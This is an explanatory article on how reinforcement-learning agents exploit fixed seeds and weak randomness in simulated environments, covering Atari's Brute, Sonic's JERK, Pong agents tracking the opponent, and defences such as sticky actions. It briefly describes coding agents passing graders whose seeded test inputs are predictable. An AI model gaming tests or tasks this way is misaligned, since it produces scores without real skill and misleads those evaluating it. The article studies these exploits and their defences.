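# How agents exploit hidden determinism and randomness flaws in training environments

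## How simulated environments produce chance

A simulated environment is a computer program in which an artificial agent acts and collects a score. It may be a video game, a model of a robot arm, or a programming task with automatic tests. Most environments include events that look random, such as enemies appearing at odd moments, cards dealt in no visible order, or test inputs that change between runs. But an ordinary program calculates its random-looking numbers, and the same calculation from the same starting point gives the same numbers again. An agent trained to raise its score can exploit this repetition without learning the skill the designers intended. Researchers have documented this in many kinds of agents, from those that played Atari games in the 2010s to the coding and research agents of 2026.

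### The learning loop

Most of these agents learn by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. At every moment the environment is in some state, which for a game is everything in the machine's memory, such as positions, lives and timers. The agent receives an observation, typically the picture on the screen, which may show only part of the state. It picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number as its reward. This repeats until the episode ends, for example when the player loses the last life, and the environment resets. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes the policy to raise the total reward.

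*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual formal model of an environment, which assigns a probability to each possible next state given the current state and action. A program that implements this model needs a supply of numbers to turn those probabilities into actual events.

### A generator small enough to run by hand

A simulated environment gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator (PRNG), a deterministic procedure that turns an internal state into numbers that look random. A value called the seed sets the starting state and therefore determines every number the PRNG will produce.

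One old design, the linear feedback shift register, works on a short row of bits. At each step it compares certain bits, called the taps. With two taps, the result is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The row then shifts one place to the right, the last bit drops off, and the result enters on the left as the new "random" bit. Ngo and Williams, in *Entropy Lost*, a study of the generators in old Nintendo games, use a four-bit example with taps on the third and fourth bits and the seed 0101. Its first six steps go like this:

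| State | Third and fourth bits | New bit | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1010 |
| 1010 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1101 |
| 1101 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1110 |
| 1110 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1111 |
| 1111 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0111 |
| 0111 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0011 |

After fifteen steps the register is back at 0101. It has output 111100010011010, and it will repeat those fifteen bits forever. Four bits allow sixteen states, and this register passes through all of them except 0000, where it would stay because two matching bits produce a 0.

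A register of n bits can run for up to 2ⁿ − 1 steps before it repeats, which is more than four billion steps for 32 bits. Programming mistakes can make it repeat much sooner. Donkey Kong on the Nintendo console set aside 64 bits of memory for its register, but the code shifted them in the wrong direction, and only 15 affected the sequence. Ngo and Williams found the same sequence of 32,767 bits in hundreds of Nintendo games.

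Newer generators follow the same principle with different arithmetic. A linear congruential generator multiplies its state by one constant, adds another, and keeps the remainder after division by a third number, the modulus. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, defaults to a permuted congruential generator, which scrambles that state before outputting any of it.

Output that looks random to one observer may be predictable to another. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, on scaled-down permuted generators. With a 16-bit state, a model trained on one type of generator saw 128 outputs from a generator of that type with unfamiliar constants, then predicted the rest almost perfectly. The number of outputs it needed grew as half the square root of the modulus, up to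 the largest size they tried, 22 bits. Plain linear congruential generators are easier to predict, and *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports success with moduli up to 2³².

NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state. If the square-root rule held at that size, which is a long extrapolation, a model would need about 2⁶³ outputs to predict it. An agent is therefore very unlikely to predict a good modern generator from its outputs alone. In practice, the weakness is usually that someone reused a seed.

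### The simulator as one deterministic machine

Write s for the state of the game proper, a for the agent's action, and g for the hidden state of the generator. One step of a seeded simulator is then

s′ = f(s, a, g)
g′ = h(g)

where f stands for the rules of the game and h for the generator's update. There is no chance in either line. Given the starting state and the seed, the agent's actions settle everything that follows. The whole is a deterministic environment, meaning one in which the same starting state and the same actions always give the same outcome, provided that "state" includes g.

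In *PEGASUS* (2000), Ng and Jordan built a training method on this way of writing a simulator. In one of their examples, an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3. The program takes a number between 0 and 1 and picks the first state if the number is at most 1/3. Any set of transition probabilities can be written this way, and they note that most computer simulators already are. They also showed that an observer who sees only the state s, not the random numbers, sees exactly what a truly random environment would produce. This requires the numbers themselves to be random, which a fresh, unpredictable seed for each episode approximates well. If every episode uses the same seed, the environment responds to the same sequence of actions in the same way every time, although a single episode still looks random to anyone watching it.

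Fixing the random numbers can be sensible. Ng and Jordan draw a batch of random sequences in advance and score every candidate policy on the same batch, so that no candidate wins by a lucky draw. For the scores to be reliable, the policies must choose on the basis of s alone, and the batch must be large enough for the complexity of the policies being compared. Their guarantee that scores on the batch lie close to true scores depends on the second condition. Using a single sequence with a policy flexible enough to memorise it falls well outside that guarantee.

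### When a list of moves is enough

An open-loop policy is a fixed list of actions that the agent carries out regardless of what it observes. Under a closed-loop policy, the agent chooses each action based on the current observation. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a closed-loop policy has no advantage over an open-loop one.

To see why, take the best closed-loop policy there is, run it for one episode, and write down its actions. Now play the list back blind. The start is the same and so is the first action, so the second state is the same too. The next action on the list is the one the policy chose in that very state, so the third state matches as well, and so on to the end, with the same reward at every step. (If the policy itself picks actions at random, its average score is an average over many lists, and at least one of those does no worse than the average.)

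*A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2024) presents algorithms that deliberately learn only a list of actions, and uses them to swing up a pendulum without any feedback. The paper also explains that a list needs one action for each time step, whereas a closed-loop policy needs one for every state the system could be in. The list is therefore often easier to find, and training that rewards only score does not favor the closed-loop policy.

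When outcomes vary, the argument fails at the second state. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two moves, each up or down. Going down first earns 20 whatever the second move is. Going up first leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, a second "up" earns 30 and "down" earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Both fixed lists of moves that begin with "up" therefore average 15, so the best list begins with "down" and earns 20. A policy that goes up and then chooses its second move based on the state it reached earns 30 every time. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) describes a short route with an obstacle in either the left or the right passage, which is worth taking only if the agent can see where the obstacle is before choosing a passage.

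If Murphy's example runs with a fixed seed, "up" always lands in the same place. One of the two lists that averaged 15 then scores 30, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it came from that list or from the policy that looks.

### Ten coin flips

So far the list has only matched honest policies, but it can do far better than any of them where the environment is supposed to contain real chance.

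Suppose an agent has to guess ten coin flips and gets one point for each correct guess. The flips come from the four-bit register above, with 1 for heads, and the seed is 0101 in every episode, so the flips are always 1111000100. An agent that memorises this sequence scores 10 out of 10 in every episode. An agent that guesses at random averages 5 and gets all ten right about once in 1,024 episodes.

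The memoriser doesn't need to see the flips. It can start with any list of guesses, change one guess per episode, and keep the change if the total goes up. Eleven episodes are enough to get every guess right.

If each episode instead gets a fresh seed and a good generator replaces the toy register, the memorised list is right only half the time, and its average score falls from 10 to 5. The honest guesser still averages 5. No policy can average more than 5 on a fair coin, so the earlier score of 10 reflected the environment more than the agent.

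Fresh seeds keep an agent from memorising outcomes, but it can still predict them if the generator is weak enough. The toy register's state is just its last four outputs, so an agent that has worked out the rule can watch four flips, calculate the other six, and average about 8 correct guesses on seeds it has never seen.

### The Atari 2600 and its human source of randomness

Much of the early evidence comes from the Atari 2600, a games console released in 1977. Learning agents play dozens of its games in emulation through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard software for this. According to Machado and colleagues, the original console had no source of entropy, meaning nothing a game could read to get an unpredictable number.

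Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, describe how programmers varied their games despite a fixed seed. Games commonly used a linear feedback shift register, and its seed had to be stored in the cartridge, so it was the same for every copy and every session. The program stepped the register once per frame (one screen refresh), including during the title screen, so the register's state at the start of play depended on how long the player took to press start. Kevin Horton recommended the same method in a 2001 post to a mailing list for 2600 programmers, and noted that a player would have to press start in the right sixtieth of a second to get the same game twice. Someone whose reaction varies over a range of two seconds is in effect choosing among 120 starting points. Other games used the player's moves during play as a source of randomness.

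The same trick works on later consoles. According to Scientific American's *These math tricks can make rare Pokémon appear out of nowhere*, Pokémon Emerald always starts its random number generator from seed zero and advances it about 60 times a second. Human players with a stopwatch and a published list can pick the moment that produces the creature they want.

Memory chips in the physical machine can hold stray values when the power comes on, so "no source of entropy" is slightly too strong. Horton's code mixed these values into the seed. In the forum thread *startup values of the 2600*, the hobbyist Omegamatrix reported finding them on every 2600 console he tried, though another member got only zeros from his. Stella, the emulator inside the ALE, has an option that either randomises the memory at reset or fills it with zeros, according to Ubuntu's manual page. Horton mentions that in Fraction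 Fever, a game for the rival ColecoVision console, the register never leaves the all-zero state under one emulator, so all the platforms come out the same.

The unpredictability in these games had come from the human player, and a software agent removes the human delay too. The agent starts on the same frame in every episode and can repeat a sequence of inputs exactly. In the ALE as researchers first used it, each game began in the same state, and in almost all games the agent's actions determined everything that followed.

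### Four routes, and how they differ from a bad reward

Agents can exploit flawed randomness in four ways. The first and simplest is fixed dynamics, where every episode starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same results, so a memorised list of actions works. The Brute, a search program for Atari games, uses this method. Second, when an environment has only a few seeds, the agent can memorise the world that each one produces. Third, in some simulators the agent's actions affect the random number generator, so the update is g′ = h(g, a) instead of h(g). This can happen because one action uses an extra random number or because the generator advances while the player waits. The agent can then get favourable random outcomes by choosing its actions, as in Pokémon Red. Fourth, coding agents can exploit predictable test data. If a grader draws "random" inputs from a seed that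 anyone can reproduce, a program can be right on those inputs and wrong on others.

Agents can exploit predictable chance events even when the reward is correct, whereas the better-known failures of reinforcement learning involve a mistake in the reward. Machado and colleagues mention Atari agents that get stuck collecting small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human player would call the goal of the game. Those agents would collect just as much reward from the loop if every random event in the game were truly random. In the coin game, the rules and the reward of one point per correct guess are as the designers intended, but the flips are not truly random. Changing the reward would not help, because the memoriser would get the full reward for correct guesses until the flips themselves changed.

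## Memorised action sequences in Atari games

Some of the researchers who built the ALE also wrote a program, the Brute, to exploit its determinism. They introduced it briefly in 2015, and Machado and colleagues described the full algorithm in 2017. The Brute searches for a good sequence of moves and plays it back. It has no neural network and does not try to interpret the screen image.

### How the Brute searches

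The Brute treats the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far in an episode as its current state. The screen alone would be ambiguous, because the timers in the console's memory can differ even when two screens are identical, and the same action may then have different results. In a deterministic emulator, identical histories always end in the same state.

The histories form a tree. The root is the empty history at the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each episode traces a path from the root to a leaf, where the game ends. At every node, the Brute stores what happened after each action it has tried there. Because the ALE is deterministic, the Brute can return to any node by replaying the moves that led there, and it needs to try each action only once, since a second try would give the same result. In a game with real randomness, an agent would have to repeat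 an action many times to estimate its average result, and it would rarely get the opportunity, because the probability of reproducing a long history shrinks exponentially with its length.

When an episode ends, the Brute works back from the leaf to the root and updates the value of each action on the path:

q(h, a) = r + max over b of q(h′, b)

Here h is the history so far, a the action, r the reward that followed, h′ the history with that step added, and b any action available next. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so they never have the highest value.

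An example is a game of three moves, each left or right. In the first episode the agent happens to play left, left, right, and earns 1 point on the second move. Working backwards, it values the last move at 0, the second at 1 and the first at 1. In the second episode it plays left, right, left, and earns 3 points on the last move, so it values both that move and the "right" before it at 3. After an opening "left", a second "left" is now worth 1 and a "right" is worth 3, so the opening move is worth 3 as well. From then on the agent plays left, right, left, unless a random move takes it elsewhere.

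The stored value is a lower bound on the best possible score from a position, because the agent has already collected that many points from there and an untried branch may hold more. To find such branches, the Brute occasionally picks a random action instead of the best known one. It does this less often at nodes it has visited many times, and the rate is below 1% after a thousand visits. A single random move can take the agent out of the known tree, where all actions tie at minus infinity, so it chooses at random until the game ends. If the random ending scores higher than the old one, the backward pass makes it part of the new best list of actions.

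This keeps the search close to one promising path. Machado and colleagues justify this by arguing that in most Atari games the overall goal matters more than any individual action.

### Where blind search wins and loses

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods that choose actions based on the screen image. Deep Q-Network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring. Sarsa, an older method, estimates the same thing from hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of coloured blobs. Each method played 50 million frames of each game, and the scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

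| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in two games and lost clearly in the other three. Its design suggests that its success depends on whether random play earns points, because the search improves its list only when a random ending earns more than the stored one. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, measured random play at about 219 points in Asterix and 138 in Space Invaders, but zero in Freeway. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road where collisions send it back, and random steps up and down hardly ever complete a crossing.

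A second weakness is that the Brute cannot apply what it learns in one branch to another. A DQN agent that has learned to step through a gap in the traffic can do so at every crossing in the episode. For the Brute, the second crossing starts from a new history with no stored values, so it has to find each crossing separately by luck. This may also explain why the Brute scored less than half as much as DQN in the submarine game Seaquest, even though random play does earn about 70 points there.

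Long games make both problems worse. An episode could last up to 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play, so 50 million frames might allow only about 2,800 attempts. After an exploratory move, a DQN agent can keep playing well from the unexpected position, but the Brute can no longer use anything it had memorised beyond that point. The averages in the table include episodes disrupted this way, so the Brute's best list in each game probably scored more than the table shows.

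The Brute did better in the 2015 report, where it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. That comparison used a different evaluation protocol, so it doesn't conflict with the two wins out of five in the later test. Either result was a problem for research that used the ALE to measure general competence, because a program that ignored the picture could outscore agents that learned from it. The Brute's scores drop sharply when the emulator sometimes repeats an earlier action at random, as the next section describes.

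### A Frogger search in 2025

Ten years later, the Stanford researchers Li, Hao and Fulop rediscovered the method while testing language models on Frogger for *Frog Soup* (2025). The player guides a frog across five lanes of traffic and then a river, where it must land on logs and turtles. Each step forward earns a point. To find out how complex a list of moves the deterministic version required, the researchers wrote a depth-first search, which follows one line of play as far as it can, then backs up to the last point with an untried move and tries it. Their search saved a copy of the emulator at every frame and tried each of the five available actions. They learned of the Brute only afterwards.

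Starting between frames 110 and 140, the search could reach 8 points, which meant getting the frog across the road and two rows into the river. This took 35 simulated steps and 90 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. Advancing one more row took at least another 1,320 steps and 23 minutes, and the attempt at 10 points ran out of memory. The search could not detect when two action sequences had led to nearly the same position.

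From these results Li and colleagues projected a score of 32 to 36 for a full game with four lives, which is four times 8 or 9. This assumes that the agent can find an equally good list for each life, although the traffic will be in a different position each time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model that received object positions as text, scored at most 32 over five lives when it saw no past rewards, and at most 45 when it did. The open model QwQ-32B scored 17. Both models are now out of date, but a blind list of moves would have been competitive with them at the time.

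The Frogger search has to save and reload the emulator's state, which many realistic environments don't allow. The Brute only has to restart the game and replay its moves. Go-Explore, covered in a later section, gets much further by returning to saved states.

### Fixed sequences outside Atari

Memorised action sequences played without using the screen have also done well in environments with a little randomness. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced an OpenAI benchmark built on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, in which the reward depends mainly on how far right the character gets. Its baselines included JERK ("Just Enough Retained Knowledge"), which uses rewards but ignores the screen.

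JERK begins by running right for 100 steps at a time, with occasional jumps. If the reward has stopped rising, it goes left for 70 steps, jumping periodically, and then tries right again. At the end of the episode, it stores the list of actions up to the point where the total reward was highest. In later episodes it either explores in the same way or replays the best list so far. The chance of a replay starts at 25% and rises steadily, reaching 100% three quarters of the way through training.

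Each method had one million steps on each of 11 test levels, and could score up to 10,000 points per level:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 |
| JERK | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 |
| PPO, trained first on other levels | 3,128 |
| Humans | 7,438 |

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a widely used method for training neural networks by reward, and Rainbow is an improved version of DQN. JERK beat Rainbow on four of the levels, but on Lava Reef it scored 267 against Rainbow's 2,624. Nichol and colleagues attribute JERK's lead over PPO to its perfect memory and its tailored exploration. The tailoring matters for interpreting the result because the script's writer already knew that Sonic levels mostly reward running right and jumping, whereas PPO had to learn this.

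To discourage scripted solutions, the benchmark randomly delayed each action by one frame, with a probability of one in four. JERK therefore keeps a running average of the rewards for each list of actions, whereas the Brute could rely on a single try. The noise was mild because a delayed action arrived only a sixtieth of a second late and the next one could still arrive on time, so the delays did not accumulate.

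Walking robots provide a more surprising case. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, replaced the learned policy with a simple wave for each joint:

target position = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Each joint can have its own amplitude a, phase shift φ and offset b. All the joints share two speeds for the angle θ, one while the sine is positive and another while it is negative. An optimiser adjusts these numbers using only the total reward of each episode. The policy is open-loop, so a program could calculate all the targets before the robot takes its first step. A standard low-level controller then drives each joint towards its target.

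Raffin and colleagues tested the waves on five standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, in which bodies such as a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant" have to move forward. With about a dozen adjustable numbers, the waves performed about as well as PPO, which needed 800 times as many. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a stronger learning method, did better than both on most tasks. When the researchers added noise to a sensor or made it fail, SAC's performance fell quickly, but the waves' performance didn't change because they didn't use the sensor. Random pushes did worsen the waves' performance, because the policy couldn't react to them.

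They then trained both methods in simulation for a cat-sized robot with springs in its joints, and ran the results on the real machine:

| Method | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Open-loop waves | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked only in the simulator. The waves produced the fastest walk on record for that robot.

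So an open-loop policy can be a legitimate solution. The Brute's list fits one exact sequence of events in one program, while the walking rhythm still worked on a physical robot whose motors the simulator had not modelled. Walking over flat ground is repetitive, so a steady rhythm is a sensible way to do it. But if a policy that reacts to nothing can match PPO on these tasks, a good score is poor evidence that an agent can keep its balance. A test with random pushes would be more informative.

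### Pong agents that follow the opponent

An agent can also exploit predictable behaviour while watching the screen. In Atari Pong, the agent and a computer-controlled opponent each move a paddle up and down to hit a ball. The opponent follows a fixed rule that makes its paddle track the ball's height with a slight delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) recorded the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. The paddle may even be the better guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

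The researchers discovered the shortcut because one of their agents chooses its actions using a readable tree of rules about named objects. In Pong, the rules compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, the scores of this agent and of ordinary neural-network agents fell to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the neural networks had not revealed the shortcut, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a competent player.

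Hiding the opponent also produces a picture that the agents never saw in training, which alone might have confused them. In a further test in 2025, Delfosse and colleagues left everything visible but made the opponent stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the game slightly easier, and people who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes did about as well as before, with their average score going from −15 to −12 on a scale from −21 to 21. DQN fell from 19 to −15, and PPO from 18 to −15. IMPALA, a method that used a more elaborate network, fell only from 9 to 6, so dependence on the opponent is not inevitable.

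Unfamiliar combinations of positions could still explain part of the drop in the neural networks, whose rules nobody can read directly. The evidence is stronger for the agent with readable rules. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from that agent's inputs and retrained it, it learned to play Pong well whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

Unlike an agent replaying a memorised list of actions, an agent using this shortcut reacts to what it sees and can handle ball paths it hasn't seen before. Randomising the agent's actions therefore doesn't remove the shortcut. In both studies, the emulator repeated the previous action a quarter of the time during training (known as sticky actions), and the agents still learned to follow the opponent. The random repeats changed when the agent's own paddle moved, but the opponent still tracked the ball as closely as before.

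## Random starts and sticky actions

A memorised list of moves can fail if the starting state or the effect of the moves varies. Some fixes vary the starting state and leave the rest of the game deterministic. Others interfere with the agent's actions throughout the episode, as sticky actions did in the Pong studies.

### How much chance each fix adds

The usual way to vary the start is to delay the agent's control by a random number of frames, most often between 0 and 30. During the delay, the software sends only idle moves, called no-ops. The game's timers and PRNG can still advance, so the agent starts in one of up to 31 states.

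Information theory measures unpredictability in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. A choice among 31 equally likely starts has log₂ 31, or 4.95 bits, of uncertainty, and the episode has no other randomness, however long it lasts.

Sticky actions add chance as the game goes on. At the standard setting, the emulator repeats the previous action with a probability of 0.25. Each frame on which the agent requests a different action from the last one executed therefore adds

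−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits.

With sticky actions, a frame adds no randomness if the agent requests the same action again, because a repeat changes nothing. An agent that changes its action on seven frames has already faced more uncertainty than a random start of up to 30 no-ops can add to a whole game.

The same arithmetic works for the other common fixes:

| Fix | What it randomises | Amount of chance |
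|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 no-ops | Starting state | 4.95 bits per episode |
| 0 to 499 no-ops | Starting state | 8.97 bits per episode |
| 100 starts from human play | Starting state | 6.64 bits per episode |
| Sticky actions at 0.25 | When a new action takes effect | 0.81 bits per frame with a change |
| Random action 5% of the time, 18 actions | Which action takes effect | 0.47 bits per action |
| Random frame skip of 2, 3 or 4 | How long each action lasts | 1.58 bits per action |

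These figures are upper limits because a random draw matters only if it changes the game. Machado and colleagues report that initial no-ops have no effect in Freeway, so the 4.95 bits add no variation there.

Even where the wait does matter, 31 starts are few enough to memorise. The Brute includes observations in its history, so it can build a separate tree for each recognisable start, but this takes up to 31 times as much searching. Less searching may be needed, because all 31 starts lie on the single path the game follows when nobody touches the controls. An agent that can tell from the screen that 12 no-ops have passed can wait for another 18 and reach exactly the state that follows 30, so one memorised list of actions is enough for every start.

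### Two evolved agents on 61 games

In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone tested how well different kinds of randomness expose memorisation. Their two agents were neural networks evolved with NEAT, a method that varies a population of networks and keeps the ones that score well. The first, memorizing-NEAT, evolved on fully deterministic games, and the researchers knew it memorised sequences of actions. The second, randomized-NEAT, evolved on the same games but with a random action forced on it 0.5% of the time. It scored lower than memorizing-NEAT in deterministic games but coped better with disturbances.

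Their criterion for a good fix was that it should lower the memoriser's scores without changing those of randomized-NEAT. They tested three kinds of randomness on all 61 games the ALE then supported, and rescaled the scores so that games with large point totals would not dominate.

| Randomness | Effect on memorizing-NEAT | Effect on randomized-NEAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 499 no-ops at the start | Different score in 60 of 61 games | Considerable harm |
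| Random action with a small probability at each frame | Drastic drop, even at 0.5% | More harm than from repeats |
| Repeat of the last action with a small probability | Drop as large as from random actions | Very little harm |

The one game in which no-ops made no difference to the memoriser was Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. (That list of 60 should include Freeway, which is hard to square with the later report that no-ops do nothing there. The waits in the 2015 test were up to 16 times longer, and Freeway is a timed game, so they may simply have used up playing time.)

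A random action on one frame in 200 can ruin an agent that relies on a memorised sequence of actions. The chance of getting through 1,000 frames, about 17 seconds of play, without a random action is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%. After the first random action, the rest of the sequence no longer matches the state of the game.

Hausknecht and Stone suggest that no-ops may be too harsh a form of randomness, because they hurt the honest agent more than intended. A player who does nothing for 499 frames, or more than eight seconds, may already be in trouble. The usual limit of 30 is much milder.

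Randomized-NEAT handled repeated actions better than random ones, even though it had evolved with random actions, which makes the result for repeated actions more convincing. However, both agents came from the same evolutionary method, and the result for each setting comes from a single evaluation of the 61 games.

Hausknecht and Stone also warned that if the emulator silently replaces an action, the agent may credit the outcome to the action it chose rather than the one the emulator carried out. If the emulator reports the change, every learning program needs a more complicated interface. They thought two-player games might eventually be the best solution, since the other player would make the game unpredictable.

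### The sticky-action rule

Machado and colleagues turned the idea of repeated actions into a standard. Let a be the action the agent requests at frame t, and Aₜ the action the emulator actually executes. Then

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς
Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

where ς, a form of the Greek letter sigma, is the stickiness. They wanted the executed action to depend only on the current request and the previously executed action. They also wanted a rule that would not make the games harder for agents that had never relied on determinism, and one that would work without changes to the emulator or the games.

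The usual value of 0.25 comes from tests with human players. It was the highest value at which they could not detect any lag, according to *Environment Specifications*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, the non-profit that now maintains the ALE.

Suppose a memorised list contains 20 frames in a row on which the action changes. Each change takes effect on time with probability 0.75, so the probability that all 20 do is 0.75²⁰, about 0.3%, or one in 315. With 100 such changes, the probability is about three in ten trillion.

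A late action does not always spoil the result. A list that holds each button for a long time and changes only three times runs on schedule in 42% of attempts, and a delay of one frame may do no harm in the others. An agent that always requests the same action is unaffected. Sticky actions are therefore effective against lists that need precise timing, but a crude script can still succeed, much as JERK did despite the random delays in the Sonic benchmark.

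How late does an action arrive if the agent keeps requesting it? For a delay of exactly k frames, the emulator has to repeat the old action k times, each with probability ς, and then execute the new one, with probability 1 − ς. The draws are independent, so

P(delay = k) = ςᵏ(1 − ς).

The 2017 paper prints this with the two probabilities swapped, as (1 − ς)ᵏς. The difference is large at a stickiness of 0.25:

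| Delay in frames | Correct formula | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| 2 | 4.69% | 14.06% |
| 3 | 1.17% | 10.55% |
| 4 or more | 0.39% | 31.64% |

The printed version implies an average delay of three frames, but the true average is a third of a frame. It also contradicts the paper's rule that a new action takes effect immediately with probability 1 − ς. The error is in the description of the delay and does not affect the rule.

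Most agents do not choose a new action on every frame. With a frame skip of 4, the agent holds each choice for four frames, and the emulator draws again on each frame until the new action takes effect. The chance of losing an action altogether falls from 25% to 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, and the new action is in force for an average of 3.67 of its four frames, so the agent keeps nearly all of its control. Over 20 changes of action, there is a 92% chance that all of them take effect for at least one frame, but only a 0.3% chance that all of them begin on time, so an exact repetition of the episode remains unlikely.

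The frame skip makes sticky actions add randomness more slowly. A changed action held for four frames adds about 1.08 bits of randomness, compared with 3.25 bits for four single-frame changes.

Sticky actions also let the agent try to cancel its previous action. This matters in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off the edge. An agent about to land on an edge cube can release the joystick early, and the old action will probably stop before it carries the agent off. If the emulator instead imposed a random delay on each command, the old action would continue until the delay ended, whatever the agent did.

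### The Brute and DQN under sticky actions

Machado and colleagues then repeated their comparison of the Brute, Sarsa and DQN with a stickiness of 0.25. All three methods trained with sticky actions for 50 million frames. The Brute estimated how often each action led to each outcome, so it had at least a formal way to handle randomness. Each table cell shows the score without sticky actions, then the score with them.

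| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, the two games in which it had beaten DQN. In those games and in Seaquest, its scores were not far above those of random play. The long histories stored in its tree almost never recur when actions are sticky.

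DQN's largest loss was 11%, in Asterix, and in two games it scored slightly higher than before. Sarsa lost between 1% and 19%, with the largest loss in Space Invaders. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute suffered substantially, which is fair, although a 19% loss is still noticeable. Some of the loss may reflect a harder game, since an agent that cannot fully control its timing will sometimes miss even with a good policy.

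*Dopamine*, a later paper by the Google researchers Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), compared DQN with Rainbow, with sticky actions on and off. Here too, sticky actions usually lowered scores modestly, though Rainbow seemed to benefit from them in Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN either way. A stable ranking matters more than the scores themselves in research that compares learning methods.

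The ranking may not always be stable. Castro and colleagues also took four agents whose published results came from games without sticky actions and ran them under common settings that included sticky actions. In Seaquest, C51 led under the published settings and IQN led under the common ones. Both agents are relatives of DQN that predict a range of possible future rewards rather than just the average. Several other settings also changed, such as whether losing a life ends a training episode, so the new order may be unrelated to sticky actions.

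Scores from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable. When Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) compiled the best published results on difficult Atari games in *First return, then explore*, they left out work tested only with no-ops, a protocol they called deprecated. This affected the comparison for Pitfall, where some earlier agents had scored points without sticky actions but none had done so with them. They also objected that DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on every game under easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

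### Other ways to add chance

Human starts are a more varied alternative to no-ops. A person plays the game, the researchers save states along the way, and each test episode begins from one of those states. This can put the agent into situations it would never reach by waiting at the start, so it is a stronger test of whether a skill carries over. But the game is deterministic from then on, so the Brute can still memorise a continuation for each saved state.

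Someone also has to choose the starting states, and the choice affects the scores. In Pong, the winner needs 21 points, and an agent that starts late in a match cannot earn all of them. Machado and colleagues point out that results from different human starts are therefore not comparable.

Varying only the start has the advantage of leaving the agent in full control of its actions, but the agent can still trigger a bug in the game with a perfectly timed sequence. Machado and colleagues mention Q\*bert as a game where this is possible. Sticky actions make such timing unreliable.

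Uniform action noise replaces the agent's choice with a random action a small part of the time. Many agents already explore this way during training, so the noise is familiar to them. It is hard on agents in games where one wrong move is fatal, and Q\*bert is again the standard example. John Carmack, the video-game programmer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies, estimates in its *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that the player spends half the time at an edge of the pyramid, where a random push in the wrong direction costs a life. In Breakout, moving left instead of right for four frames as a fast ball approaches often loses the ball. According to the same notes, agents that act randomly 10% of the time score much worse than those that do so 1% of the time.

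Sticky actions cause less trouble of this kind because any unintended action is one the agent recently chose. If the agent is standing still near an edge, repeating its last action leaves it standing still.

Random frame skips were already part of OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of training environments, before sticky actions became the standard. Each action lasts for a random number of frames, typically two, three or four. The agent always gets the action it asked for, and only the duration varies. Machado and colleagues considered this the closest alternative to their own rule, but they had several objections to it:

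- It forces every agent to use a frame skip, and the agent cannot react to anything that happens before the current action ends.
- Actions still take effect immediately, so the agent has perfect reaction time.
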